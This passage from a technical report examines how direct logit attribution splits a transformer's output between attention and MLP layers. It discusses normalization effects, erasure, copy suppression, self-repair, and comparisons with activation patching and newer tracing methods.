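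With this solution, a block's credit depends on the order in which vectors are added to the stream. If the stream starts at (3, 0) and a block adds (0, 4), the logit goes from 1.414 to 0.849 and the block is credited with −0.566. If the stream starts at (0, 4) and a block adds (3, 0), the logit goes from 0 to 0.849 and the block is credited with 0.849. The final vector is the same in both cases, so DLA would assign 0.849 to (3, 0) and nothing to (0, 4) each time. The method also treats unfinished streams as if they were final, which is known to give implausible predictions in some language models.

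Trędowicz and colleagues tested the averaged direction on 2,000 clips from each of two video datasets. A method scores higher if restoring its top-ranked regions quickly brings back the classifier's prediction, and if removing them quickly destroys it. With regions ranked across both space and time, the averaged direction scored 0.390 and 0.452 on the two datasets, compared with 0.373 and 0.414 for the unmodified direction that DLA would use. With whole frames ranked instead, the unmodified direction did slightly better on one dataset (0.156 against 0.154). The gains are modest, and these tests don't show that they would carry over to language models or to a split between attention and MLP layers.

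### When the split changes

On a single prompt, σ cancels out of the shares, so the normalization introduces no error if the only question is which terms make up the logit. Across prompts, entropy neurons can shift the share of averages because they raise σ on some kinds of text, such as repeated passages, which gives those prompts less weight.

The error matters when someone uses the split to predict what would happen if attention or the MLP layers contributed less. Suppose we scale down a group's output by a small fraction ε. To a close approximation, the logit L falls by

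ε × L × (s − p)

where s is the group's signed share of the logit and p = (c · z) / (z · z) is its share of the stream's length. For the component (0, 4), s is 0 and p is 16/25, or 64%. Like the signed shares, the length shares of all components add up to 100%, with the embedding included.

Suppose attention supplies 60% of a logit and the MLP layers supply 40%. With the normalization included, each one's effect is its share of the logit minus its share of the residual stream's length. If attention has 30% of the length and the MLP layers have 20%, the effects are 30 and 20. Both are halved, so the split is still 60/40. If attention has 10% of the length and the MLP layers have 35%, the effects are 50 and 5, and the split becomes 91/9. If the MLP layers have 60% of the length, their effect is −20, so scaling them down raises the logit.

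The error therefore preserves the split between groups only when their length shares are in the same ratio as their logit shares. The risk of distortion is fairly low for a head with a large share of the logit difference and a small share of the length, and greatest for a layer that writes a long vector with little direct effect on the answer. Readers could tell these cases apart if papers reported length shares alongside DLA figures.

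Two models with identical DLA splits could still respond differently to the same reduction in their MLP layers. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia differ in how much they rely on σ, which is a reason to expect such differences between model families.

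## How later layers erase, oppose and replace earlier contributions

Every layer reads the residual stream before adding to it, so a later layer's output can depend on what earlier components wrote. Some later components remove an earlier output from the stream by writing its negative. Some lower the logit of a token that earlier layers promoted. Others change their output only when a researcher ablates an earlier component, and compensate for part of the lost contribution. DLA measures each contribution separately, so it can't show that one depends on another.

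### Erasure in a four-layer model

A transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that some components clear away information that later layers no longer need. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an instance of this in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

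They measured how much of a component's output b is present in another vector a with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if a contains the negative of b. On 300 samples of text, the ratio for the output of head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero) in the residual stream stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1. The median ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 added their outputs. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed a median of 91% of its output.

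The six heads could write in the opposite direction to L0H2 without reacting to it. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the six heads' value input, which determines what a head copies but not where it attends. They left the output in the residual stream. The median ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, so the heads remove L0H2's output because they read it.

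Janiak and colleagues then applied DLA to the logit difference between the model's two highest-ranked tokens, at every position in 30 samples. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that disappeared when L0H2's output was removed from the value input. The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. For each unit of logit difference that DLA attributed to L0H2, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average. This is less than the 91% because the logit difference depends on only one direction, and the heads need not erase every direction equally well.

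Janiak and colleagues also constructed prompts on which DLA would mislead. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each that makes the token a natural continuation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and DLA shows L0H2 promoting "bottom". But the head's contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with input from 300 unrelated texts. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads to which DLA attributed large contributions.

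L0H2 promotes "bottom" over "top" even in texts that have nothing to do with cupboards. This does contribute to the sum, but it resembles a bias more than a step in working out the answer. The replacement test does not demonstrate erasure, because a constant contribution that no later head removed would give the same result. The evidence for erasure comes from the earlier experiments. The four prompts also can't show how often DLA misleads, because Janiak and colleagues chose them as cases where it would.

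### How erasure changes the split

Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit, and later components subtract 4 in response to the head's output. Direct logit attribution credits the head with 5. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1.

The effect on the split depends on which components do the erasing. In the invented models below, other attention heads add 2 and one MLP layer adds 3. The embedding adds nothing and σ stays fixed. The absolute split counts heads individually, and the MLP layer that erases is not the one that adds 3.

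| Model | Attention | MLP layers | Signed split | Absolute split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head adds 1, nothing erases it | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Head adds 5, other heads erase 4 | 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 | 3 | 50/50 | 79/21 |
| Head adds 5, an MLP layer erases 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 117/−17 | 50/50 |

All three models produce a logit of 6, and removing the head lowers it by 1 in each. Erasure by attention heads, as in GELU-4L, does not change the signed split but raises attention's absolute share. Erasure by an MLP layer changes the signed split sharply. The absolute split remains equal in the last row only because of the numbers chosen.

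A head's direct contribution can even have the opposite sign from its total effect on the answer's logit. If the later components subtracted 6 instead of 4, removing the head would raise the logit by 1, although its DLA would still be 5. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists such sign changes among the errors of direct scores. It also lists cases where later heads amplify a head's output, which makes the direct score too low.

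### Neighbouring layers in larger models

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for a similar pattern in seven families of open models. They compared the sum of each layer's attention and MLP outputs with the next layer's sum, on about 100,000 tokens of text.

In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions. The cosine between their outputs averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 for some pairs. If both outputs have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes 20% of what the first one wrote, far less than the 91% in GELU-4L. The removal was selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where the next layer almost completely reversed some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output and reinforced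 others.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output within the next layer's input. The next layer opposed that output more strongly as they made it larger, which is good evidence that the later layer reacts to the earlier one. OLMo 7B learns this pattern during training, since it was absent early on and appeared about a fifth of the way through.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. They could still contain the kind of erasure found in GELU-4L. A comparison of neighbouring layers would probably miss it, because in GELU-4L the output of head L0H2 stayed in the residual stream for a whole layer before other heads removed it.

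The MLP layers seem to cause most of the reversals. Their outputs opposed those of both the preceding attention layer and the preceding MLP layer, while attention layers tended to reinforce one another. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors, which can shrink without any change along the unembedding direction. If the same pattern held for contributions to the logits, it would lower the MLP layers' signed share, as in the last row of the table. The effect on the split could still be small, because the reversals were strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which contributed little to the answers in the Llama model that Dotsinski and colleagues studied.

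### Heads that suppress copying

Erasure removes a vector regardless of how it affects the next-token prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that specifically opposes predictions of words already in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small promote "love". Head L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

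The head's weights fit this description. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to that token. For 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. In a similar calculation for attention, the head matched a predicted token most strongly with an earlier copy of itself 96% of the time.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only its negative effect on the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities over a large sample of web text. Most of the head's effect on the loss is direct, so DLA captures most of what this head does.

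Opposing heads can make a model more accurate. Most other heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, but L10H7 reduces its confidence, which can help because extra confidence gains little when a prediction is right and loses a lot when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues don't claim that such heads form for this reason. They also consider that the heads might correct a crude tendency to copy learned early in training, or counteract a side effect of using the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. The last explanation can't be complete, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though in a weaker form.

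The sign of L10H7's contribution depends on whether the right answer is already in the prompt. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer appears earlier, so suppressing copying lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", the head helps the right answer by suppressing a wrong one. In the prompts that pair "iPhone" with "Google", suppressing the copied word helps the true answer, "Apple". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that the heads supporting the fact in such prompts suppress copying in general, and would also suppress a true statement if the prompt contained one. A head that does the same thing on every task can therefore raise attention's signed share on some tasks and lower it on others.

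*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces a related kind of suppression through training. In the task with two names, the repeated name is the wrong answer. Models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters each have a head that attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. The direct contributions of these heads were −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27, respectively. Before this suppression develops, the models promote the repeated name, which makes their answers worse. Attention's contribution to the logit difference can therefore change considerably during training.

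### Opposition spread over many components

Large opposing contributions don't always come from a dedicated head. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the predicted token's logit among single neurons and single attention channels (one dimension of a head's internal output) in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, the contributions in favour add up to eight times the net total, and the absolute values of all contributions sum to 15 times the net total.

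The number of components that count as important depends greatly on whether opposing contributions cancel out in the total. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin needed 53 components to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute contributions.

Oskin argues that most of the opposition does not serve to reject wrong answers. To test this, Oskin compared pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. Removing eight components that promoted the winning token changed the prediction on 30 to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight that suppressed the losing token made the model predict that token on only 8 to 26% of pairs, and removing components that suppressed any other token had a similar effect.

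These results are compatible with copy suppression, because Oskin did not select pairs in which the losing token had already appeared in the text, and eight channels are only part of a head, since each head in GPT-2 small has 64. The results do suggest that a large absolute sum is weak evidence of components reacting to one another. Much of the sum may come from dividing the model into very small parts.

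### The Hydra effect

If later components oppose an earlier one, ablating the earlier one reduces the opposition. Other components may also take over its function. Both are forms of self-repair, and both make the ablation look less damaging than DLA would suggest.

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in their Chinchilla model. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, then recalculated every later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also lowered the top token's logit less than before.

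Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. If such a layer has a DLA of 2, removing it lowers the logit by about 0.6. Later layers' compensation was also quite regular at some depths, and at layer 23 of 32 the ablated attention layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in it. Very early layers showed no such relation, because their direct contributions were close to zero even though ablating them had large effects.

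Which type of layer compensates for an ablation depends on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations of earlier attention layers, most of the response came from other attention layers. After ablation of layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that stopped erasing, which raised their net contribution. The split between attention and MLP contributions in the intact model can't be used to predict either shift.

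The components left out of the 69/30 split for factual recall in Pythia-2.8b may include MLP layers that react to attention in this way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Backup heads and released suppression

On the task with two names, McDougall and colleagues separated the two kinds of self-repair in GPT-2 small. They ablated the three name mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, and measured how the direct contribution of each later head to the logit difference changed. A head's share of the repair is its change divided by the sum of the changes over all later heads.

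Two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the repair because they had less of a prediction to suppress once the name movers were gone. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contributed little in the intact model. These heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so without the name movers they attend to "Mary" more and copy the name themselves.

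A suppressing head has a large negative contribution in the intact model, so DLA shows that something opposes the answer. But a backup head's contribution may be near zero, in which case DLA can't distinguish it from a head with no role in the task.

### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs outside special tasks. They ablated individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B by substituting each head's output on unrelated text. In several of the smaller models they used 1 million tokens from The Pile. They defined self-repair as

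self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head has a DLA of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the earlier example of a head that adds 5, the self-repair is −1 − (−5) = 4, all of it because later layers no longer erase the head's contribution.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in all three families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct contribution, but that contribution had no clear relation to the effect of ablating the head. Subtracting a fixed percentage for repair therefore cannot turn DLA into a measure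 of importance.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization, because ablating a head usually lowers σ. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. They warn against reading the figure as precise. They clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. An average of 30% could mean a moderate repair on most tokens, or a complete repair on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if later components and σ together restored 60% of a head's contribution, and σ alone restored 30%, then σ would account for half of the repair.

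Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons that stop erasing when a head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B. On over 40% of the tokens where that head contributed most, a single neuron in the final MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

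In that Pythia model, the final MLP layer usually raised the correct token's logit overall, even while some of its neurons erased part of a head's contribution to that logit. Splitting the attribution by layer would hide this erasure because it counts only each layer's net effect. Splitting it by neuron would include the erasure in the MLP layers' absolute share, but would not separate it from opposition unrelated to the head.

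### Standing opposition or replacement

Papers from 2026 disagree about what self-repair is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation already exists in the intact model as a fixed opposition between components, and that ablation only releases it. The paper tests this in four instruction-tuned models from different families and on the name task in GPT-2 small.

In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another and finds two separate effects. The backup heads' net contribution rises with each removal, and copy suppression fades almost to nothing. These effects seem to arise differently. Hiding the retrieval heads' output from the suppressing heads alone weakens the suppression, but hiding it from the backup heads alone does not make them compensate. The backup heads therefore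 probably respond through other components in between.

Replacement and opposition may be more alike than they look. Suppose a backup head would add 2 on its own, but the name movers' output reduces this by 2. The backup head's net contribution is 0, and ablating the name movers raises it to 2. One could say that the backup head replaces the name movers or that they no longer suppress it. DLA can't distinguish a head with canceling influences from an inactive one because it uses only the head's final output.

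Evidence for self-repair now comes from a fair range of models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also reports it in OPT and Llama models, but its experiments remove unequal contributions from each model, so the amounts of repair are not directly comparable. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) shows the Hydra effect emerging during the training of toy models. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, Oskin found that removing the 4 to 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42 to 50% of the sum of those contributions.

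Researchers agree less on why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, but Chinchilla repairs itself and was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may each improve the current prediction, so that a later layer makes whatever improvements an earlier one did not. They also note that induction heads, for instance, do not appear to have backups, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. The amount of repair could therefore depend on the task, even within one model.

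### What a direct contribution tells us

DLA's figures remain correct despite these mechanisms. With σ fixed, a component's DLA is exactly what its output added to the logit on that run. For example, a name mover head that copies "Mary" produces the answer in the intact model, whether or not a backup head could have done so in its absence.

McGrath and colleagues leave open which component is responsible for the output in such a case, and suggest that formal theories of causation might help. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a perfectly repaired head has a single "true effect". They also note that ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, so some of the repair may be a side effect of the experiment. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that DLA has overestimated a component's contribution.

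This defence is stronger for self-repair than for erasure, because a backup head does nothing until someone intervenes, while an erasing component cancels part of the logit on every normal run. DLA reports both the 5 that the head wrote and the 4 that later components removed, and the sum is correct. But the 5 alone does not measure the head's importance, and the −4 does not show that an MLP layer opposes the answer independently of what the head wrote.

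Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. A head that always promotes "bottom" over "top" then helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so its signed contributions tend to cancel. Averaging does not help with absolute shares if researchers take absolute values first. It also does not help when the erased contribution is specific to the prompt, as it was for the attention layers in Chinchilla.

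One could also assign the −4 to the head that caused it, which would give all three models in the table a signed split of 50/50. But this requires interventions to find out which earlier outputs each later component responds to, and when a component responds to several at once, there may be no unique way to divide its contribution among them.

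## How direct shares compare with total effects

An early layer can matter greatly and still have almost no DLA, as in Chinchilla, because its effect comes mainly through later layers that use its output. No later layer uses the last layer's output, so its total effect equals its direct effect, apart from the change in σ. DLA is therefore a better guide to importance near the end of a model than near the start. If one type of layer has more of its effect through early layers, its direct share will understate its importance.

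### Tracing an MLP contribution back to attention

Suppose a model has one attention head, followed by an MLP layer with a single neuron. The head adds 1 to the logit difference directly. The neuron receives 3 from the head's output and 1 from the embedding and subtracts a threshold of 2, for an activation of 2. Each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the logit difference, so the neuron adds 3. The embedding adds nothing directly, and σ stays fixed. DLA attributes 25% of the total of 4 to attention and 75% to the MLP layer.

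However, most of the neuron's input came from the head. One way to account for this is to divide the neuron's contribution of 3 among its inputs in proportion to their size. The head supplied three quarters of the input, so it gets 2.25 in addition to its own 1. Attention's share rises from 25% to 81%, the embedding gets the other 19%, and the MLP layer gets nothing.

Another way is to assume the neuron stays on and multiply each of its inputs by 1.5. This assigns 4.5 to the head, 1.5 to the embedding and −3 to the threshold. Adding attention's direct contribution brings its total to 5.5, more than the whole logit difference.

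Removing one part at a time and recomputing the rest gives another result. Without the head, the neuron's input is 1, which is below the threshold, so the neuron stays off and the logit difference falls from 4 to 0. Without the embedding, the neuron's activation falls to 1 and the logit difference falls to 2.5.

| Method | Attention | Embedding | MLP layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
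| Divide the neuron's output in proportion to its inputs | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep the neuron switched on, with the threshold counted under the MLP layer | 5.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 4 |
| Remove one part at a time | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 8.5 |

The total effects in the last row add up to more than twice the logit difference because the head and the neuron are both necessary for the same 3. Unlike DLA figures, they can't serve as shares of the output.

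Tracing can also move credit the other way, from attention to the MLP layers, as with the fact about the Colosseum.

### Attribution and patching in reward models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* made an early comparison on a large model by applying both logit attribution and activation patching to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It used them to find a small set of heads and MLP layers that act directly on the answer letter. This showed that both methods were practical at that size, but a search for components with direct effects can't establish how much other components matter indirectly.

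Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared attribution with patching across whole reward models and found almost no agreement between the two methods. A reward model scores a complete response instead of predicting a token, and developers use these scores to train language models towards responses that people prefer. It has a single vector in place of the unembedding matrix, so its score splits into contributions from attention and MLP layers much as a logit does.

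Nadaf tested Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In both models, the last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories. In Skywork-Reward, the MLP layer before it was in the top ten almost as often.

For the comparison with patching, Nadaf used only one pair per category. While the model processed the preferred response, Nadaf replaced one layer's output at every position with that layer's output on the rejected response and recorded the change in the score. Repeating this for all 64 attention and MLP layers took about half an hour per pair. The table gives the rank correlation between the layers' absolute attributions and their absolute patching effects, which would be 1 if the two orders matched and −1 if they were reversed.

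| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the last MLP layer had the largest attribution, at 5.60, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP layer had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. On the correctness pair, three attention layers in the first half of the model had the largest patching effects, so even the type of layer with the largest effect can differ between pairs.

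Six comparisons are too few to establish a negative correlation in general. A few extreme layers can also change the result. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes of the effects instead of their ranks, was 0.42.

Nadaf explains the small patching effects of late MLP layers by redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when one of these layers is removed. Redundancy can't explain the small effect of the last MLP layer, because no later layer could compensate. Apart from the normalization, swapping that layer's output changes the score by the difference between its contributions to the two responses. The layer may have contributed about the same to both. DLA would then correctly show a large contribution to the score, and patching would correctly show that the layer did little to separate the two responses. The library's treatment of the final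 normalization could also have distorted the attribution.

The two measurements also cover different positions in the text. The attribution includes only what a layer writes at the last position, while the patch replaces the layer's output at every position. Patching the first MLP layer therefore overwrites much of the information later layers receive about the response. The resulting change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average score gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in that category. The patch may well have put the model in a state that neither response would produce.

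There are two other reasons the result may not carry over to language models. Reward models are trained only on differences between scores, so a layer can add the same amount to every response's score without affecting any preference, much like adding a constant to all raw logits. ArmoRM also combines 19 scores using weights that depend on the prompt, and the library approximates this combination with a single average direction. Still, the large effects of early layers fit what McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla, so that part of the result is unlikely to be specific to reward models.

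### Heads that retrieve information from long texts

Direct contributions were better at finding a group of heads that a model needs for one task. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* studies questions about one relevant sentence hidden in a long text. The question may share no words with that sentence. For example, the model might have to answer "Yuki" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

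The method splits each head's direct contribution to the logit of the right answer by the token the head attended to. The score is the contribution from the relevant sentence minus the contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. This removes any boost the head gives the answer regardless of where it attends. The formula omits σ. The method scores only heads, so it gives no split between attention and MLP layers.

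The researchers tested the scores in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They ablated the highest-scoring heads and measured how well the answers matched the right ones on 800 new questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 heads ablated, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

| How the researchers chose the heads | Match with the right answer |
|---|---|
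| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Direct contribution from the relevant sentence | 0.000 |
| Attention to the relevant sentence | 0.148 |
| Attention to tokens that the model then copies | 0.292 |

Ablating random heads left the match at 0.358 to 0.402. The model could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic without its 50 highest-scoring heads, so removing them had not simply broken it.

This is good evidence that direct contributions can identify a set of heads with a large total effect. However, selecting heads by contribution did not always work better than selecting them by attention. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the 20 heads that attended most to the relevant sentence reduced the match to 0.118, while ablating the 20 with the highest contribution scores reduced it only to 0.369.

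The size of a head's direct contribution was not enough to predict its total effect. Some heads contributed strongly to the right answer's logit, but mainly from irrelevant parts of the text, and ablating them hardly affected the answers. An ordinary absolute share would include their contributions in full.

Agreement was also much weaker for individual heads. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the researchers removed or scrambled the relevant sentence, then restored one head's original output at a time. The 10 heads with the largest effects included only 2 of the 10 with the highest contribution scores in Qwen3-8B, and 3 of the 10 in Gemma-3-12B. This is more overlap than chance would give with hundreds of heads. Still, both methods placed most of their top heads in the upper layers.

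In Gemma-3-12B, the contribution scores also identified several heads in the first layer that patching did not. Later layers might cancel what these heads write, or the heads might belong to a group in which no single member is necessary. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* lists three things that a direct score leaves out: the final normalization, the reactions of later heads, and the way later MLP layers can turn a head's output into support for the answer. The researchers tried to correct the first two with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that predicts the final logits from the residual stream at that layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the corrected scores revealed two heads in layer 11 that the direct scores had missed. Ablating the top heads by the corrected scores did more damage than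 ablating the top heads by the direct scores when the group was large, but less when it was small.

No such linear map can account for the third omission. If a head's output supports the answer only after an MLP layer transforms it, the head's score is low with or without the correction. This is partly true of the head in the invented example, since three of the four units that depend on it reach the output through a neuron.

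### A different method under the same name

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) studies which components a transformer uses to choose operators such as "sin" and "log" in symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of data points. It reports a negative result for "direct logit attribution", but it uses that term for activation patching, which means replacing one component's output at a time and measuring the change in the logit. The result therefore has no bearing on the formula in this report.

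Van Breda and Acar then replaced the outputs of all components and restored the originals one by one, starting with the component that had the largest effect. For "sin", the first 50 restorations brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all of its components to regain its original performance. They conclude that the method is poorly suited to finding circuits. Their result suggests that effects measured one at a time can be a poor guide to which components work together.

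The DLA formula would not apply to the components they studied, which belong to an encoder, a separate stack of layers that turns the data points into vectors. A decoder reads those vectors and produces the logits. An encoder component adds nothing to the decoder's residual stream, so it has no direct contribution to measure.

### Following contributions through later layers

Patching captures indirect effects but usually requires a separate run of the model for each component. Several newer methods estimate these effects in one or two passes by holding parts of the model at their values from the original run. The remaining computation is then linear or nearly linear, so researchers can trace one component's contribution through later layers.

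Each method needs a rule for passing credit through an attention head. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to, and the match between them determines its attention weights. It then copies values from those positions. A rule can credit the components that supplied the values, or those that determined where the head attended by shaping the queries and keys. Each method also needs a rule for dividing a neuron's output among its inputs, and the invented example showed how much that choice can matter.

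Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the residual stream into parts, such as one for each head in a layer, and send each part through the rest of the model. They hold the attention weights and the neurons' activations fixed. A head passes each part on through its values only. If aₘ is what part m contributes to a neuron's input, then that part receives the following share of the neuron's output:

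share of part m = exp(aₘ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

The parts always add up to the model's actual residual stream. In the invented example, the head would receive 88% of the neuron's 3, bringing attention's total to 3.64 out of 4.

The rule also gives credit to parts that contribute nothing. If one head contributes 2 to a neuron's input and 32 other parts each contribute 0, the head receives 19% of the neuron's output and the other parts share the remaining 81%. Because the attention weights stay fixed, a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends.

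Hong and colleagues tested their scores on factual recall and indirect object identification, the task with two names, by setting the highest-ranked heads and neurons in Llama 2 7B to zero. Accuracy fell more sharply than when they ranked components by activation size or by a gradient-based estimate of patching. These results support the ranking, but the comparison did not include DLA, and setting outputs to zero is a different test from patching in outputs from another prompt.

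Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, start with the answer's unembedding vector and work backwards through the layers. For each layer, they estimate which direction in the residual stream would raise the answer's logit once the later layers have processed it. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at its layer. DLA is the special case in which the direction is the same at every layer.

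Their standard setting gives half of the weight at each head to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. Many current models have MLP layers that multiply two signals, one gating the other, and each signal gets half. Scores for input tokens worked best with 50 to 70% of the weight on the content that heads and neurons pass along, but scores for components worked best with about 20%, leaving the rest for the queries, keys and gates. Any split based on these scores would therefore depend on how these weights are set.

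Jantsch and colleagues also checked the scores against activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Across 200 prompts from the task with two names, the correlation between the scores and the patching effects was 0.80, and 14 heads ranked in the top 20 on both measures. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a clear effect but only 0.39 among all heads. They attribute the lower figure to about 900 heads whose effects were so small that noise could change their order.

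That explanation is reasonable, and the method appears to be good at finding the heads that matter most. But a split has to add up the contributions of all heads, including the 900 weak ones, and of the MLP layers, which this check did not cover. The method's scores for input tokens also do not add up to the logit. On a set of factual prompts, their normalized error was 0.73, where 0 is a perfect match.

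In another test, Jantsch and colleagues set all components to zero except those with the highest scores. On the task with two names, keeping only a tiny fraction of the components raised the probability of the right answer to more than 140% of its original value. The probability then fell as they restored more components, some of which counted against the answer. Ranking heads by the size of their activations did slightly better overall on this task (92.9 against 86.9 on a combined score), but the new method did clearly better on factual recall (123.5 against 92.8).

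Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, start with DLA, using centred unembedding vectors and the model's own σ. They then pass each component's direct contribution back to the components that produced its input, and repeat this until all of it reaches the input tokens. For an MLP layer, they divide the contribution first among its neurons and then among the components that fed each neuron.

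In the basic version of the method, credit passes through a head via its keys, with the query held fixed. On the prompt about the Colosseum, this would credit whatever made the head attend to the name. The MLP layers that supplied the fact would receive credit only to the extent that they helped attract the head's attention. Another version splits the credit equally among keys, queries and values, so the share assigned to early MLP layers could differ between the two versions.

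On 100 prompts from the two-name task, the method ranked the correct name as the most important input token 97% of the time in GPT-2 small. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it did so on every prompt. It also recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. Chen and colleagues report that knockout experiments confirm their scores for the strength of connections between components. These results concern tokens and connections, so they do not show whether the method assigns the right totals to attention and MLP layers.

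Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in 2025. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, the type of network that Goodfire trained for the greater-than task. The graph connects the transcoder's features to one another and to the output while holding the attention weights and normalization scales fixed. Chen and colleagues point out that the method requires training a separate transcoder for each model. The features approximate MLP outputs, and attention appears only in the connections between features, so counting credit by feature would give attention no share.

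| Method | Credit through a head | Credit through an MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | None: the head keeps it | None: the layer keeps it |
| DePass | Values | Softmax over the inputs to each neuron |
| Layer-wise target propagation | Half values, a quarter each queries and keys | Half through the gate, half through the signal it controls |
| Key-value path decomposition (Chen and colleagues) | Keys, or a third each keys, queries and values | In proportion to the inputs to each neuron |
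| Attribution graphs | Values | Through transcoder features |

None of these methods comes with a published split of credit between attention and MLP layers. They also don't provide one automatically, because a method that traces all credit back to the input leaves none for either type of layer. To get a split, a researcher has to decide where to stop tracing or how much credit a component keeps when it transforms what it receives.

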